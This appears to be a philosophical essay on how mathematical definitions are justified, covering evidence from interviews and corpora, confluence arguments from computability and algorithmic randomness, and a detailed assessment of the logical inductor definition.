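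Weak mixing has even more justifications. It answers Hopf's question about two copies, as well as two other questions from 1932. John von Neumann also valued it because it expresses the idea that events far apart in time are almost independent. That reason became more important as research on chaos grew in the 1960s, although the definition had not changed.

People can also be wrong about what justifies a definition. Ornstein produced a second definition of Bernoulli systems to avoid mentioning infinite sequences. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Lawrence Sklar later defended it as capturing an informal idea of randomness. Werndl replies that their description also fits systems that are not Bernoulli.

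Werndl claims that all these kinds of justification have been widespread in mathematics since 1900. She bases this on her own knowledge of the field and on a few further examples, including two from the branches of mathematics that Lakatos discussed. The examples are enough to refute the view that proof generation is the only reasonable kind of justification, but establishing the wider claim would take a survey.

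### Definitions for a proof checker

More recent cases come from mathlib, a shared library maintained by users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (Gusakov, Nelson and Watt, 2025) reports that these users often settle on a definition by trial and error. They prove standard theorems from it and rewrite it if the proofs become awkward.

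One of their cases, partly from their own work, is the matroid, which generalizes the idea of independent vectors. A matroid consists of a collection of elements and a rule for which subsets are independent. A base is an independent subset that we cannot enlarge without losing independence. The independent sets determine the bases and vice versa, so a definition needs only one of them. The mathlib definition deliberately includes both, with a clause that links them, because this makes it easier to use. Ornstein's shorter definition, by contrast, was better because it left out redundancy.

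This process resembles proof generation, but the theorems are already known and the competing definitions are often equivalent, so the trial compares how easy the definitions are to work with. Some of the difficulties come from Lean itself, so a definition that works well in mathlib may have no advantage on paper. For example, Lean users sometimes have to prove that (i + j) + k equals i + (j + k) before the software will treat two objects as having the same type.

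### Thirteen interviews

For *Definitions in practice* (Coumans and Consoli, 2023), Coumans interviewed thirteen mathematicians, whom he contacted through Dutch universities. The interviews usually lasted a little over an hour. The mathematicians' fields ranged from number theory to mathematical statistics, and their experience from under ten years to over forty. He asked them about the last definition they had made, good and bad definitions, and choices between equivalent ones.

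Two of the thirteen interviewees said that they did not really create definitions. Several others described a linear process in which they start with a problem, work out which concept it calls for, put the concept into words, and adapt the wording to their readers. Lakatos's back-and-forth between definition and proof was less prominent, though one interviewee described trying out a definition, proving things about it, and then changing it to make the work easier.

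Before Coumans and Consoli's study, Ouvrier-Buffet, who studies mathematics education, interviewed eight mathematicians and concluded that they adapt definitions to make proofs work. The two studies may not conflict, because people tend to remember a tidier process than the one they went through. Coumans and Consoli acknowledge that they recorded how mathematicians experience defining, which may differ from what mathematicians do.

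The interviewees wanted definitions to be short, simple and powerful, but which definition they preferred often depended on its purpose. One said that abstract definitions tend to give short, elegant proofs, while concrete ones are better for intuition. A set theorist preferred the school definition of "prime" for whole numbers, because we can check it by listing a number's divisors. The definition that Tappenden regards as the real one in algebraic number theory refers instead to infinitely many products.

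Some of the reasons had little to do with mathematics. One interviewee introduced a definition to make a paper clearer, following a referee's comments. Another spent an afternoon in a library looking for a good name and thought the name had contributed to the definition's success. If so, how much a definition is later used depends partly on how well it was named. Many definitions are not meant to be widely used. A specialist in dynamical systems did not expect half the mathematical world to be using hers in a hundred years.

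A sample of thirteen people who agreed to be interviewed cannot show what share of mathematicians hold any of these views. The interviewer also could not easily challenge their accounts of their own research, since an outsider cannot learn the details of a specialised topic in an hour.

### Counting "natural"

Texts allow much larger samples. Before arguing that naturalness changes over time, San Mauro and Venturi counted how often the word occurs in MathSciNet, a database of reviews of mathematical publications. Their figures, in *From Logic to Practice*, edited by Lolli, Panza and Venturi (2015), give these rates per hundred reviews:

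| Word or phrase | 1940s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| "natural" or "naturalness" | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| "naturally" | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| "natural number" | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| "simple" | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| "essential" | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Technical terms explain little of the rise in "natural". In the 2000s "natural number" and four other technical phrases, such as "natural transformation", made up only about 9 per cent of the word's occurrences. Longer reviews do not seem to explain the rise either, because they should have made "simple" more frequent too, and it became less frequent. San Mauro and Venturi guess that "natural" has taken over part of the meaning of "simple".

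The counts are good evidence that reviewers now use the word more, but much weaker evidence about definitions, because reviewers also call methods, arguments and examples natural. A count also misses judgements of naturalness expressed in other words, and it includes uses that are only a habit of style. San Mauro and Venturi themselves think counting is not enough.

D'Alessandro tried to avoid this problem in a study of explanation. He had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read a random sample of 5,000 mathematics papers and report passages where the authors discuss why a result holds, whatever words they use. This produced hundreds of useful examples. In one, the author gives a "topological explanation" of why a certain set forms a group.

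D'Alessandro made many spot checks and found the model's references accurate, but he could not tell from such checks how many passages it had missed. He had also told the model that explanatory proofs may include proofs that unify different cases, so the results are weak evidence that mathematicians connect explanation with unification without a philosopher's prompting. The instructions concerned proofs, so the study provides little direct evidence about definitions.

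### Which of the four tests do mathematicians use?

Mathematicians sometimes justify a definition by what it unifies. One of the mathematical physicists whom Coumans interviewed said that a good definition can capture what a series of examples has in common. For instance, mathematicians had constructed the real numbers in several ways, and Hilbert's definition showed that all the constructions give essentially the same structure. Werndl counts neat connections with other notions as a merit of Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, but she thinks they would not justify it on their own, because we would still need a reason to study it.

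Mathematicians also ask whether a definition is useful, but usually for the proofs they are working on. They can't justify a new definition by pointing to decades of use by other people. Historians and philosophers are the main ones who judge definitions that way, in retrospect. Users of mathlib come closer to doing so, since a definition in a shared library has to serve other people's projects.

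The interviewees also valued understanding, by which they mostly meant that a definition should make a concept easier to grasp or a complicated argument easier to manage. D'Alessandro's examples show that mathematicians look for explanations of theorems, but the idea of judging a definition by the explanatory proofs it makes possible seems to come largely from philosophers.

None of these studies compares successful definitions with failed ones. Werndl studied the established notions of her subject, and Gusakov and colleagues discussed definitions that the library had accepted. Mathematicians may have given equally good reasons for definitions that are now forgotten, so we can't tell from this evidence whether a definition that meets their demands is more likely to last.

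Independent rediscovery is not among Werndl's kinds of justification or the themes that Coumans and Consoli report. The closest idea they mention is Corfield's suggestion that "natural" may sometimes mean that mathematicians would have found the concept eventually. But Coumans did not ask his interviewees about rediscovery, so their silence is only weak evidence that mathematicians ignore it.

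## What does independent rediscovery show about a definition?

If several people reach the same definition independently, it probably reflects something about the subject as well as the people who wrote it. Logicians often make this argument, though Coumans's interviewees did not bring it up. Chen collects examples in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (2026) and calls them confluence arguments, because their evidence is that separate attempts agree. The term comes from Robin Gandy, who used it for the best-known case, the definition of computability.

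### Computability in the 1930s

In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the main problem of mathematical logic as finding a method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic, the logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some", is provable. One can show that such a method exists by producing it, but showing that none exists requires knowing exactly what counts as a method. Logicians had only a rough idea of a method, as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, in finitely many steps and without any insight.

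At Princeton, Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene worked with the λ-calculus, a notation in which one calculates by repeated substitution. It represents the number n by an expression that applies a function n times. To add 1, we apply the function once more, but subtracting 1 is hard because we can't undo an application. Church had nearly decided it was impossible when Kleene found a way in 1932. One solution is to count up in pairs, starting from (0, 0) and replacing (a, b) with (b, b + 1) at each step. After n steps, the first number is n − 1. Kleene went on to define every calculable function he tried, and Church began to suspect that the λ-calculus could express them all.

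Gödel considered Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel proposed any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would prove that the λ-calculus covered it. In lectures in 1934, Gödel defined the general recursive functions, whose values follow from a set of equations by fixed rules, though he was not convinced that they included every calculable function. Church and Kleene then proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the ones the λ-calculus can define.

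Turing reached his machines independently in England, as Church confirmed in *Review of On computable numbers with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. While preparing his 1936 paper, Turing learned of Church's proposal and added a proof that the two definitions agree. Emil Post published a very similar machine in the same year and predicted that it would be equivalent to the Princeton definitions.

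A proof of this kind consists of two translations. In one direction, a Turing machine can carry out the substitutions of the λ-calculus symbol by symbol. In the other, we encode everything about the machine at one moment as a number and write a λ-expression that turns this number into the number for the next moment. Applying this expression repeatedly simulates the machine. Each system can therefore compute whatever the other can.

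The equivalence proofs show that the definitions define the same class of functions. Every function in the class is calculable in the informal sense, because a person could follow the machine's program by hand. The converse, that the class contains every function a person could calculate by a fixed method, is the Church–Turing thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that the proofs do not establish this thesis.

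### Why Gödel preferred Turing's definition

The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, since several equivalent definitions could all leave out the same functions. Something like this could have happened with the primitive recursive functions, which logicians had studied since 1923. We build such a function by giving its value at 0 and a rule for getting each later value from the one before. Repeating "add 1" gives addition, repeating addition gives multiplication, and repeating multiplication gives powers.

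Two definitions can pick out the same class of functions and still leave out some calculable ones. For example, the primitive recursive functions are exactly the functions computed by simple programs in which the number of repetitions of each loop is set before the loop starts. But in 1928 Ackermann described a calculable function that is not primitive recursive. One function of this kind begins with the values 1 + 1, 2 × 2 and 3³, and uses the next operation in the series for each later value. It eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function.

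Gandy accepted that past successes could not settle the matter, because some genius might one day find "an entirely new sort of calculation". Post objected to Church presenting his thesis as a definition. Post thought the thesis was a working hypothesis, and that calling it a definition hid the need to keep checking it.

According to Kleene, Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's work. Turing had started from what a person does when calculating. The person uses finitely many kinds of symbol, sees a limited number of squares of paper at once, and can shift attention only a limited distance at each step. Their next step depends on the symbols they see and their state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Turing argued that one of his machines can imitate anyone who works within these limits. Church agreed that Turing's definition had the advantage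 of making the match with the informal idea evident without preliminary theorems.

The logician Juliette Kennedy uses the term "grounding" for this kind of support, in which one of several equivalent definitions stands out as clearly right. *Confluence and Classification* (Chen, 2024) discusses her view that agreement becomes important evidence once we have such a definition. The equivalence proofs then extend the support for that definition to the others.

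In *Formalism Freeness* (2013), Kennedy cites Gandy's view that Turing captured the informal idea so clearly that we can regard his thesis as a theorem. But in *Turing, Gödel and the "Bright Abyss"* (2017), she asks how anyone could hope to prove that a mathematical definition captures an informal idea. Both points can be right if the theorem is conditional. The thesis follows from Turing's description of a person calculating, but we still have to judge whether that description is right. Gödel later objected that the mind constantly develops, so the number of its states might increase without limit.

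The equivalence proofs did matter to Gödel for another reason. In 1946 he said that Turing's concept was important largely because it did not depend on the formalism chosen. Provability does depend on the formalism, since a sentence may be provable from one set of axioms and not from another. The equivalence proofs show that the class of computable functions does not depend on Church's notation or Turing's tape, though they can't show that this class matches the informal idea of computability.

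### Three ways to define a random sequence

The definition of randomness is a less clear-cut case. Suppose we toss a fair coin forever and write 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Every infinite sequence has probability 0, including 010101…, which hardly anyone would call random. To explain why it isn't random, we need a definition that applies to individual sequences. Franklin and Porter (2020) describe three approaches to defining randomness this way in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*.

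In 1966, Per Martin-Löf published a definition of randomness based on statistical tests. One such test detects sequences with a 0 in every even place. Its first set contains all sequences with 0 in the first even place, its second all those with 0 in the first two, and so on. The sets have probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and a sequence fails the test if it belongs to all of them. In general, a Martin-Löf test is a series of sets in which the nth has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, and a single program must be able to list, for each set, the finite beginnings that put a sequence in it. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test.

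Another approach treats randomness as incompressibility. Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a finite string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print 50,000 ones, but a program that prints the results of 50,000 coin tosses usually has to be about 50,000 bits long. There are too few short programs for most strings to be compressible. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of any given length can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

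We might call an infinite sequence random if no program can shorten any of its beginnings by more than some fixed number of bits. Martin-Löf found that no sequence meets this condition, partly because a program's length can itself carry information. Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin independently changed the measure so that no valid program is the beginning of another. Using this measure, Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that the incompressible sequences are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones.

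In the third approach, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets at fair odds on each digit in turn. A sequence is random if no allowed strategy makes unlimited money on it. Schnorr proved that this definition also gives the Martin-Löf random sequences if we allow every strategy whose winnings a program can approximate from below. The definition of a logical inductor uses a similar idea for mathematical sentences.

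Part of the proof is short. At fair odds, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 2ⁿ units is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The sequences on which the gambler reaches 2ⁿ units can therefore serve as the nth set of a test. A sequence on which the gambler makes unlimited money belongs to all of these sets, so it fails the test.

Tests, compression and betting look like different ideas, so it is impressive that the definitions of randomness based on them agree. *Randomness* (2015) reports that researchers on its foundations therefore consider the problem of defining randomness solved. Some speak of a Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis, by analogy with the Church–Turing thesis.

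### Rival definitions of randomness

Schnorr himself objected that if a program can only approximate a strategy's winnings from below, the gambler may never know how much money they have. The winnings might also grow too slowly for anyone to recognise the strategy's success. He proposed two other definitions. A sequence is computably random if no strategy with computable winnings makes unlimited money on it. It is Schnorr random if no such strategy makes money at or above some computable rate that grows without limit.

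Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse holds. Nies and Shafer (2018), in *Randomness notions and reverse mathematics*, list these definitions in a longer chain that includes stricter ones. The strictest in their chain, 2-randomness, lets the tests use a halting oracle.

One can also argue for a stricter definition. Chaitin defined a number Ω as the probability that a certain universal machine halts when fed random digits. The binary digits of Ω are Martin-Löf random, but a program with a halting oracle could compute all of them. People may reasonably disagree about whether to call such a sequence random.

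Many of the rivals also have several equivalent definitions. Schnorr randomness can be defined by tests in which the nth set must have probability exactly 2⁻ⁿ. We can define 2-randomness by tests, compression or betting if we allow a halting oracle in each. We can also define it without an oracle, using Kolmogorov's original measure. Under this definition, a sequence is 2-random if, for some fixed number of bits, infinitely many of its beginnings can't be shortened by more than that number.

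In work that Chen discusses, Porter uses this to argue against the thesis. Equivalent definitions support a claim to have captured an informal idea only if no rival definition has similar support. Every serious attempt to define computability led to the same class, whereas attempts to define randomness led to several. Porter concludes that the informal idea of randomness is not a single idea, so no one definition could capture it. This seems a better reading of the evidence than the thesis, though Martin-Löf's definition may still be the most useful one for many purposes.

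### How independent were the discoveries?

We can now separate three situations that people tend to describe as rediscovery.

- **Two people find the same definition.** Levin and Chaitin did this with their measure of complexity. The value of the evidence depends on how independent the people were.
- **Two different definitions turn out to be equivalent.** The λ-calculus and Turing machines are an example. The agreement is a theorem, so it would be informative even if one person had written both definitions.
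- **Two definitions are similar but not equivalent.** Martin-Löf and Schnorr randomness are an example. The similarity may show that people had related aims, but it does not show that they found the same thing.

Definitions in distant fields can resemble each other, as those of a quantilizer and of expected shortfall in finance do, but we need a proof before we can treat them as equivalent.

Church, Kleene and Gödel discussed the problem with one another, so they were less independent than Church and Turing. Church had offered to prove that his definition covered any plausible one Gödel might propose. Contact can influence which definitions people propose and keep, though not whether two definitions describe the same class of functions. Logicians set the primitive recursive functions aside because they left out some computable functions, and Levin and Schnorr replaced a measure of complexity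 that had failed. Lists of successful definitions omit such failures, which makes the agreement look more automatic than it was.

People who have never met may also have the same training and be working on the same problem. Church and Turing agreed partly because both were answering Hilbert's question and both assumed that a calculation proceeds by small mechanical steps. As Hartley Rogers points out in a textbook, any system that meets certain general conditions on what counts as a computation can compute only functions that Turing machines can compute. Venturi expects small groups with the same training to find more things natural. If so, their members are also more likely to rediscover one another's definitions.

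The betting definition of randomness was not fully independent of Martin-Löf's. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) reports that lecture notes from Martin-Löf's course in Erlangen had made the subject known in Germany, and that Schnorr became interested after hearing a talk about it. A better example is Osvald Demuth, a Czech mathematician who worked on constructive analysis, a version of calculus that deals with computable objects. Franklin and Porter credit him with independently discovering Martin-Löf randomness. He also independently discovered computable randomness, so his work is evidence that both definitions are natural but does not help us choose between them.

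Sometimes a class reappears in a setting where researchers' training cannot explain it. Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells, setting each cell's next colour according to its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Chen recalls that Stephen Wolfram conjectured that rules of this type could carry out any computation, and that this was later proved for Rule 110. Because the rule was not an attempt to describe a person calculating, the result is good evidence that the computable functions are a natural class, though not that they include everything a person could calculate.

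### An illustration with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how much the independence of a rediscovery matters. As an invented example, suppose a new definition has a probability of 0.2 of being natural, and someone else will rediscover it with probability 0.3 if it is natural and 0.02 if it isn't.

Of 1,000 such definitions, 200 would be natural, and people would rediscover 60 of those. They would also rediscover 16 of the other 800. So 60 of the 76 rediscovered definitions would be natural, and a rediscovery raises the probability that a definition is natural from 0.2 to about 0.79.

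If the two people had the same teachers and were working on the same problem, they might reach the same artificial definition fairly often, so we raise the probability of rediscovering an artificial definition from 0.02 to 0.15. People would then rediscover 120 of the 800 artificial definitions. Only 60 of the 180 rediscovered definitions would be natural, so the probability that a rediscovered definition is natural falls to about 0.33.

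A shared background would probably make natural definitions easier to rediscover too. If we raise that probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the answer is 0.5. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a rediscovery is if the definition is natural than if it is not. This ratio is 15 in the first example, 2 in the second and 4 in the third.

Further rediscoveries help only if they are independent of the earlier ones. With the original numbers, a second independent rediscovery would raise the probability from 0.79 to about 0.98. But if the second person had learned the main idea from the first, the second rediscovery might add almost nothing.

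The lack of a rediscovery is much weaker evidence. With the original numbers, 140 of the 200 natural definitions and 784 of the 800 others would never be rediscovered, so the probability that a definition is natural would fall only from 0.2 to about 0.15. In practice it should often fall by less, because once a definition is well known, people who need it can read about it instead of inventing it again.

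## How good a definition is the logical inductor?

Logical inductors are meant to give probabilities for unsettled mathematical questions. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) treat the degree of belief in a mathematical sentence as the price of a share in it. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

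### Prices, proofs and traders

The definition starts with a market, which is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1.

A deductive process, which is a program that slowly proves theorems, runs alongside the market. By day n it has produced a finite set of sentences, and it never withdraws one. For example, the set for day n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

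A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day. The strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far, so a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in the amount traded. An efficient trader must output its strategy for day n within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as 5n³.

To define exploitation, we need to value shares in sentences that the process has not settled. A plausible world on day n assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything proved by day n true. For each day and each world plausible on that day, we add up the trader's cash and the value of its shares. The trader exploits the market if these totals never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

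Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the deductive process proves the sentence, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. So the market is not a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, neither sentence A nor sentence B is provable, but "A or B" is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process proves "A or B", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

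### Overpriced digits

Suppose that on day n a new claim appears, which says that the digit of π in position A(n) is a 7, where A grows as fast as Ackermann's function. An efficient trader can write the claim down but has no time to calculate the digit. Suppose also that the market prices every such claim at 0.3 when it first appears, and that one in ten turns out to be true. A trader that sells a share for 30 cents has to pay $1 a tenth of the time, so it gains 20 cents on average.

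The trader also has to limit its risk. If it sold a share every day while the proofs fell further behind, its unsettled shares would accumulate, and in some plausible world all of those claims would be true. So it sells one share, waits for the process to settle that claim, and then sells another. If one of the first ten claims is true, the trader gains 30 cents nine times and loses 70 cents once, for a net gain of $2. After a thousand claims it has about $200. An early run of 7s could put it in debt, but the debt is limited because the gains average 20 cents in the long run. The trader would exploit a market that kept the price at 0.3, so a logical inductor can't keep it there.

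The trader doesn't know the price in advance. It could sell nothing at prices up to 0.15, a whole share at 0.2 or more, and a proportionate fraction in between, which keeps its strategy continuous. The argument also assumes that the claims are still true one time in ten on days when the price is high. If the price rose only when a 7 was more likely, selling would not be profitable. The general theorem therefore assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the prices, can pick out days on which 7s are more or less common. Under that assumption, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 0.1.

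If the claims were about the nth digit of π instead, an efficient trader could calculate each digit in time. The price on day n would then have to approach 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones.

### Building a logical inductor

It is not obvious that any market meets the definition, because the traders respond to the prices and the prices must be set to account for those responses. Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a market in three steps.

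The first step finds prices at which a single trader cannot make money. Given any prices, an adjustment raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The adjustment is continuous because the trader's strategy is, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. For instance, if the trader buys 1 − 2p shares of one sentence at price p, the adjusted price is p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − p, which equals p only at 0.5, where the trader buys nothing. In general, at unchanged prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither kind of trade can make money in any world.

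A program may be unable to find these prices exactly, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader therefore gains at most $1 over all days.

The second step gives traders budgets. For a budget of b dollars, a program scales down a trader's orders so that the trader loses no more than b dollars in any plausible world. If the trader's losses would stay below b dollars anyway, its orders do not change.

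The third step combines all efficient traders into one. A program can list them all by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. From day k onwards, the combined trader includes one copy of the kth trader for each whole-number budget b, with that copy's orders multiplied by 2^(−k−b). It can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. The market sets its prices each day against this combined trader.

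The proof that no efficient trader exploits the market is short:

1. Suppose one did. Its losses would have a limit, so a copy of it with a large enough budget would exploit the market too.
2. That copy is a fixed fraction of the combined trader, and the other parts can lose at most $2 between them. So the combined trader's gains would have no upper limit.
3. But the market's prices limit the combined trader's gains to $1, so there is no such trader.

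The construction shows why strategies have to be continuous. If a trader could buy the claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, it would gain at least 50 cents whatever the market did. With a new claim of this kind each day, it would exploit every market, so no theory that can express such claims would have a logical inductor. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do nothing at some price in between. A logical inductor's prices for these claims approach 50 cents so closely that efficient traders can't tell which side of it they are on.

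### Ten properties from one condition

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen demands people have made of reasoning about unproved statements, several of which go back to the 1950s and 1960s. Their algorithm meets twelve of them. They designed it to meet only two: a program can calculate the prices, and no efficient strategy can exploit them. They derived the other ten from these two.

The proofs have a common form. They assume that a property fails and describe a trader that would profit from the failure.

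| Property | How a market could fail | A trader that profits |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | A price keeps moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back | Buys low and sells high, for at least 20 cents each time |
| Coherence in the limit | A and B cannot both be true, but the price of "A or B" settles below the sum of their prices | Buys "A or B" and sells A and B, whose values cancel in every plausible world |
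| Timely learning | An efficient program lists theorems, and the nth keeps being priced below 0.9 on day n | Buys one, waits for its proof, and buys another, for at least 10 cents each |
| Calibration | Claims priced at about 0.8 come true 60 per cent of the time | Sells them, for about 20 cents each on average |
| Non-dogmatism | The price of a sentence that nobody can prove or refute falls to 0 | Buys a share at ½, another at ¼ and so on, for at most $1 in total |

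These strategies are simplified, and the full proofs replace them with continuous ones.

Timely learning makes the definition interesting. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. We can prove it for a particular input only by running the program, which may take an extremely long time. The claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n is easy to write down, so for large enough n, a logical inductor prices the nth claim close to 1 by day n, long before the deductive process proves it. It also learns to make the prices of the three possible outputs add up to about 1, even if it can't predict which output is right.

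Self-trust is harder to state exactly, but roughly, a logical inductor's probability for a claim, conditional on its later giving that claim a probability above 0.95, is at least 0.95. Its current probability for a claim also approaches the probability it expects to give on a later day. This is plausible if we think of probabilities as market prices, since anyone who could foresee a rise would buy now and sell later.

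The calibration result is weaker than its name suggests, because it applies in full only if the proportion of true claims converges. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the claims in each group are either all true or all false, depending on a digit that nobody can predict. The right price for each claim is 0.5. But after a large group of true claims, most of the claims priced at 0.5 so far will have been true, and after the next group of false ones, most will have been false.

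### Is the condition only a list in disguise?

Each of these proofs uses a different trader, so "no efficient trader" might just abbreviate a list of properties. We could similarly define a "decent market" as one with the ten properties and derive each in a line, but that definition wouldn't unify them.

The condition on traders differs from the "decent market" definition in two ways. First, it covers every efficient trading strategy, including ones that correspond to no property anybody has named. Second, a single construction shows that markets can meet the condition. For the "decent market", we would still have to prove that some market can have all ten properties at once, which is the difficult part.

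Earlier work shows how difficult it was to get these properties together, though some are easy to get separately. A program that prices every sentence at 0 until the process proves it, and at 1 afterwards, eventually gives every theorem the right price, but never before it is proved. In 2012 Abram Demski described a computable method whose probabilities are coherent in the limit, but it did not guarantee timely learning. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues described probabilities that make our confidence in a true general law approach certainty as we check more and more of its cases. Will Sawin and Demski then proved that no program can even approximate those probabilities.

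Some of the demands conflict. No computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every general law whose instances all hold, and logical inductors give up the second demand. Their algorithm also doesn't run efficiently or focus on the questions that matter for a decision, and it is unclear how well it meets the last two demands on the list. Garrabrant and colleagues chose the demands, which might have favoured their definition, but they included these five that it doesn't clearly meet. Most of the demands also came from other people, so meeting them is better evidence for the definition than meeting demands invented for the paper.

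The definition covers learning from observations as well as learning from proofs. Suppose we add to the language symbols that the axioms don't constrain, and let them stand for a sequence of observations. A logical inductor's limiting prices then predict the sequence as well as Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor does, up to a constant factor. That predictor dates from the 1960s and averages over all programs, giving more weight to short ones. It doesn't match a logical inductor in the same way, because it gives probability 0 to the set of all consistent ways of completing the axioms of arithmetic, and a logical inductor does not.

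### Why the properties hold

An older argument, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, explains why beliefs should obey the laws of probability. If they don't, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that the believer will accept and is certain to lose money on. This standard is too strict for beliefs about mathematics. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the believer doesn't. To be safe from every bookmaker, the believer would have to know all of logic.

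Ian Hacking had called for a weaker condition in 1967, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson later argued that any solution would have to consider how hard things are to compute. The definition of a logical inductor combines these ideas by letting only efficient bookmakers bet. It shows that the excessive demand for coherence at every moment came from assuming bookmakers with unlimited time. Efficient bookmakers are enough to force coherence in the limit.

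The imaginary traders are relevant even to a mathematician who never bets, because the money is only a way of keeping score. A trader is a program that looks for a pattern in which sentences are true, and its profit measures how much the prices have missed. The proof of timely learning therefore explains why the theorem is true. If an efficient program can find a pattern, a market that ignores the pattern forever has to lose to that program. This explanation covers only the long run, so it gives no reason why the prices should be sensible on any particular day.

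### Who has used it

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to choices. Its agent repeatedly picks one of several options, estimates the reward as it chooses, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses replace the traders. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

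For example, suppose an agent can choose either the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, or a known amount x. If the agent can't predict the digits, it learns to take the digit when x is less than ½ and the known amount when x is more. Oesterheld and colleagues borrow the idea of testing against every efficiently computable rival from the 2016 definition, but their criterion for a rational agent does not involve a market or prices. Oesterheld's coauthor Demski works at MIRI, as the inventors of the logical inductor did, so this only partly counts as use by outsiders.

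*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) is the clearest outside use of the definition, and also a criticism of it. The paper calls the method Garrabrant induction and describes it as the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, then proposes an alternative market. In this market, a share in "there is an x with property P" lets its owner swap it for a share in a claim about finitely many values of x. A share in "every x has property P" lets the opponent make a similar swap. Repeated swaps lead to a claim that somebody can check. As in logical induction, the traders are efficient programs.

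They want an alternative because logical inductors ignore the structure of statements about "some" and "every", depend on a particular set of axioms, and do not extend readily beyond formal logic. The first complaint is partly too strong. Since the limiting prices are coherent, "some x has property P" can't end up with a lower price than "3 has property P". But logical inductors don't guarantee that the price of "every x has property P" approaches 1 as its instances are confirmed, and no computable method can combine that guarantee with coherence in the limit. The second complaint seems fair, because the deductive process determines the axioms and the market provides no way to assess whether they deserve belief.

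Levine's survey, *Math for AI safety*, suggests another application. Two programs that can read each other's code may cooperate if each can prove that the other will. While a program is still looking for a proof, it could use a logical inductor to estimate how likely the other is to cooperate. The survey offers no theorem about this, and the open problem it poses there is about proof length, not logical inductors. The survey is evidence that the definition is worth explaining to mathematicians, but it is little evidence that they have found the definition useful.

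On the other side stands recent work by people who want something very similar. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from two conditions that Hilary Putnam set for a logic of induction. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. They prove that the conditions conflict if the probabilities give every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1 and add up correctly for sentences that exclude each other:

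1. Suppose a program could calculate such probabilities to any desired precision.
2. We could go through the sentences in order and, for each one, accept either it or its negation, always keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above 0.
3. This would produce a complete and consistent set of sentences that contains the theorems of arithmetic.
4. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can produce such a set.

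The best we can have is a limit-computable probability, and Mercier and colleagues construct one. They consider it unsatisfactory because a user never knows how close the current output is to the limit. They are still looking for a computable probability that "learns logically". One of their suggestions is to require only that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B can conclude B.

The logical inductor is an obvious candidate. A program can calculate its prices for any given day, and the theorem does not rule it out because those prices need not be coherent; only their limit must be, and the limit is not computable. Mercier and colleagues, writing nearly ten years after the 2016 paper appeared, do not cite it. One missing citation shows little about how widely people use the definition. But their paper shows that the problem matters to people who did not start from the definition,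 and their complaint about limits also applies to logical inductors.

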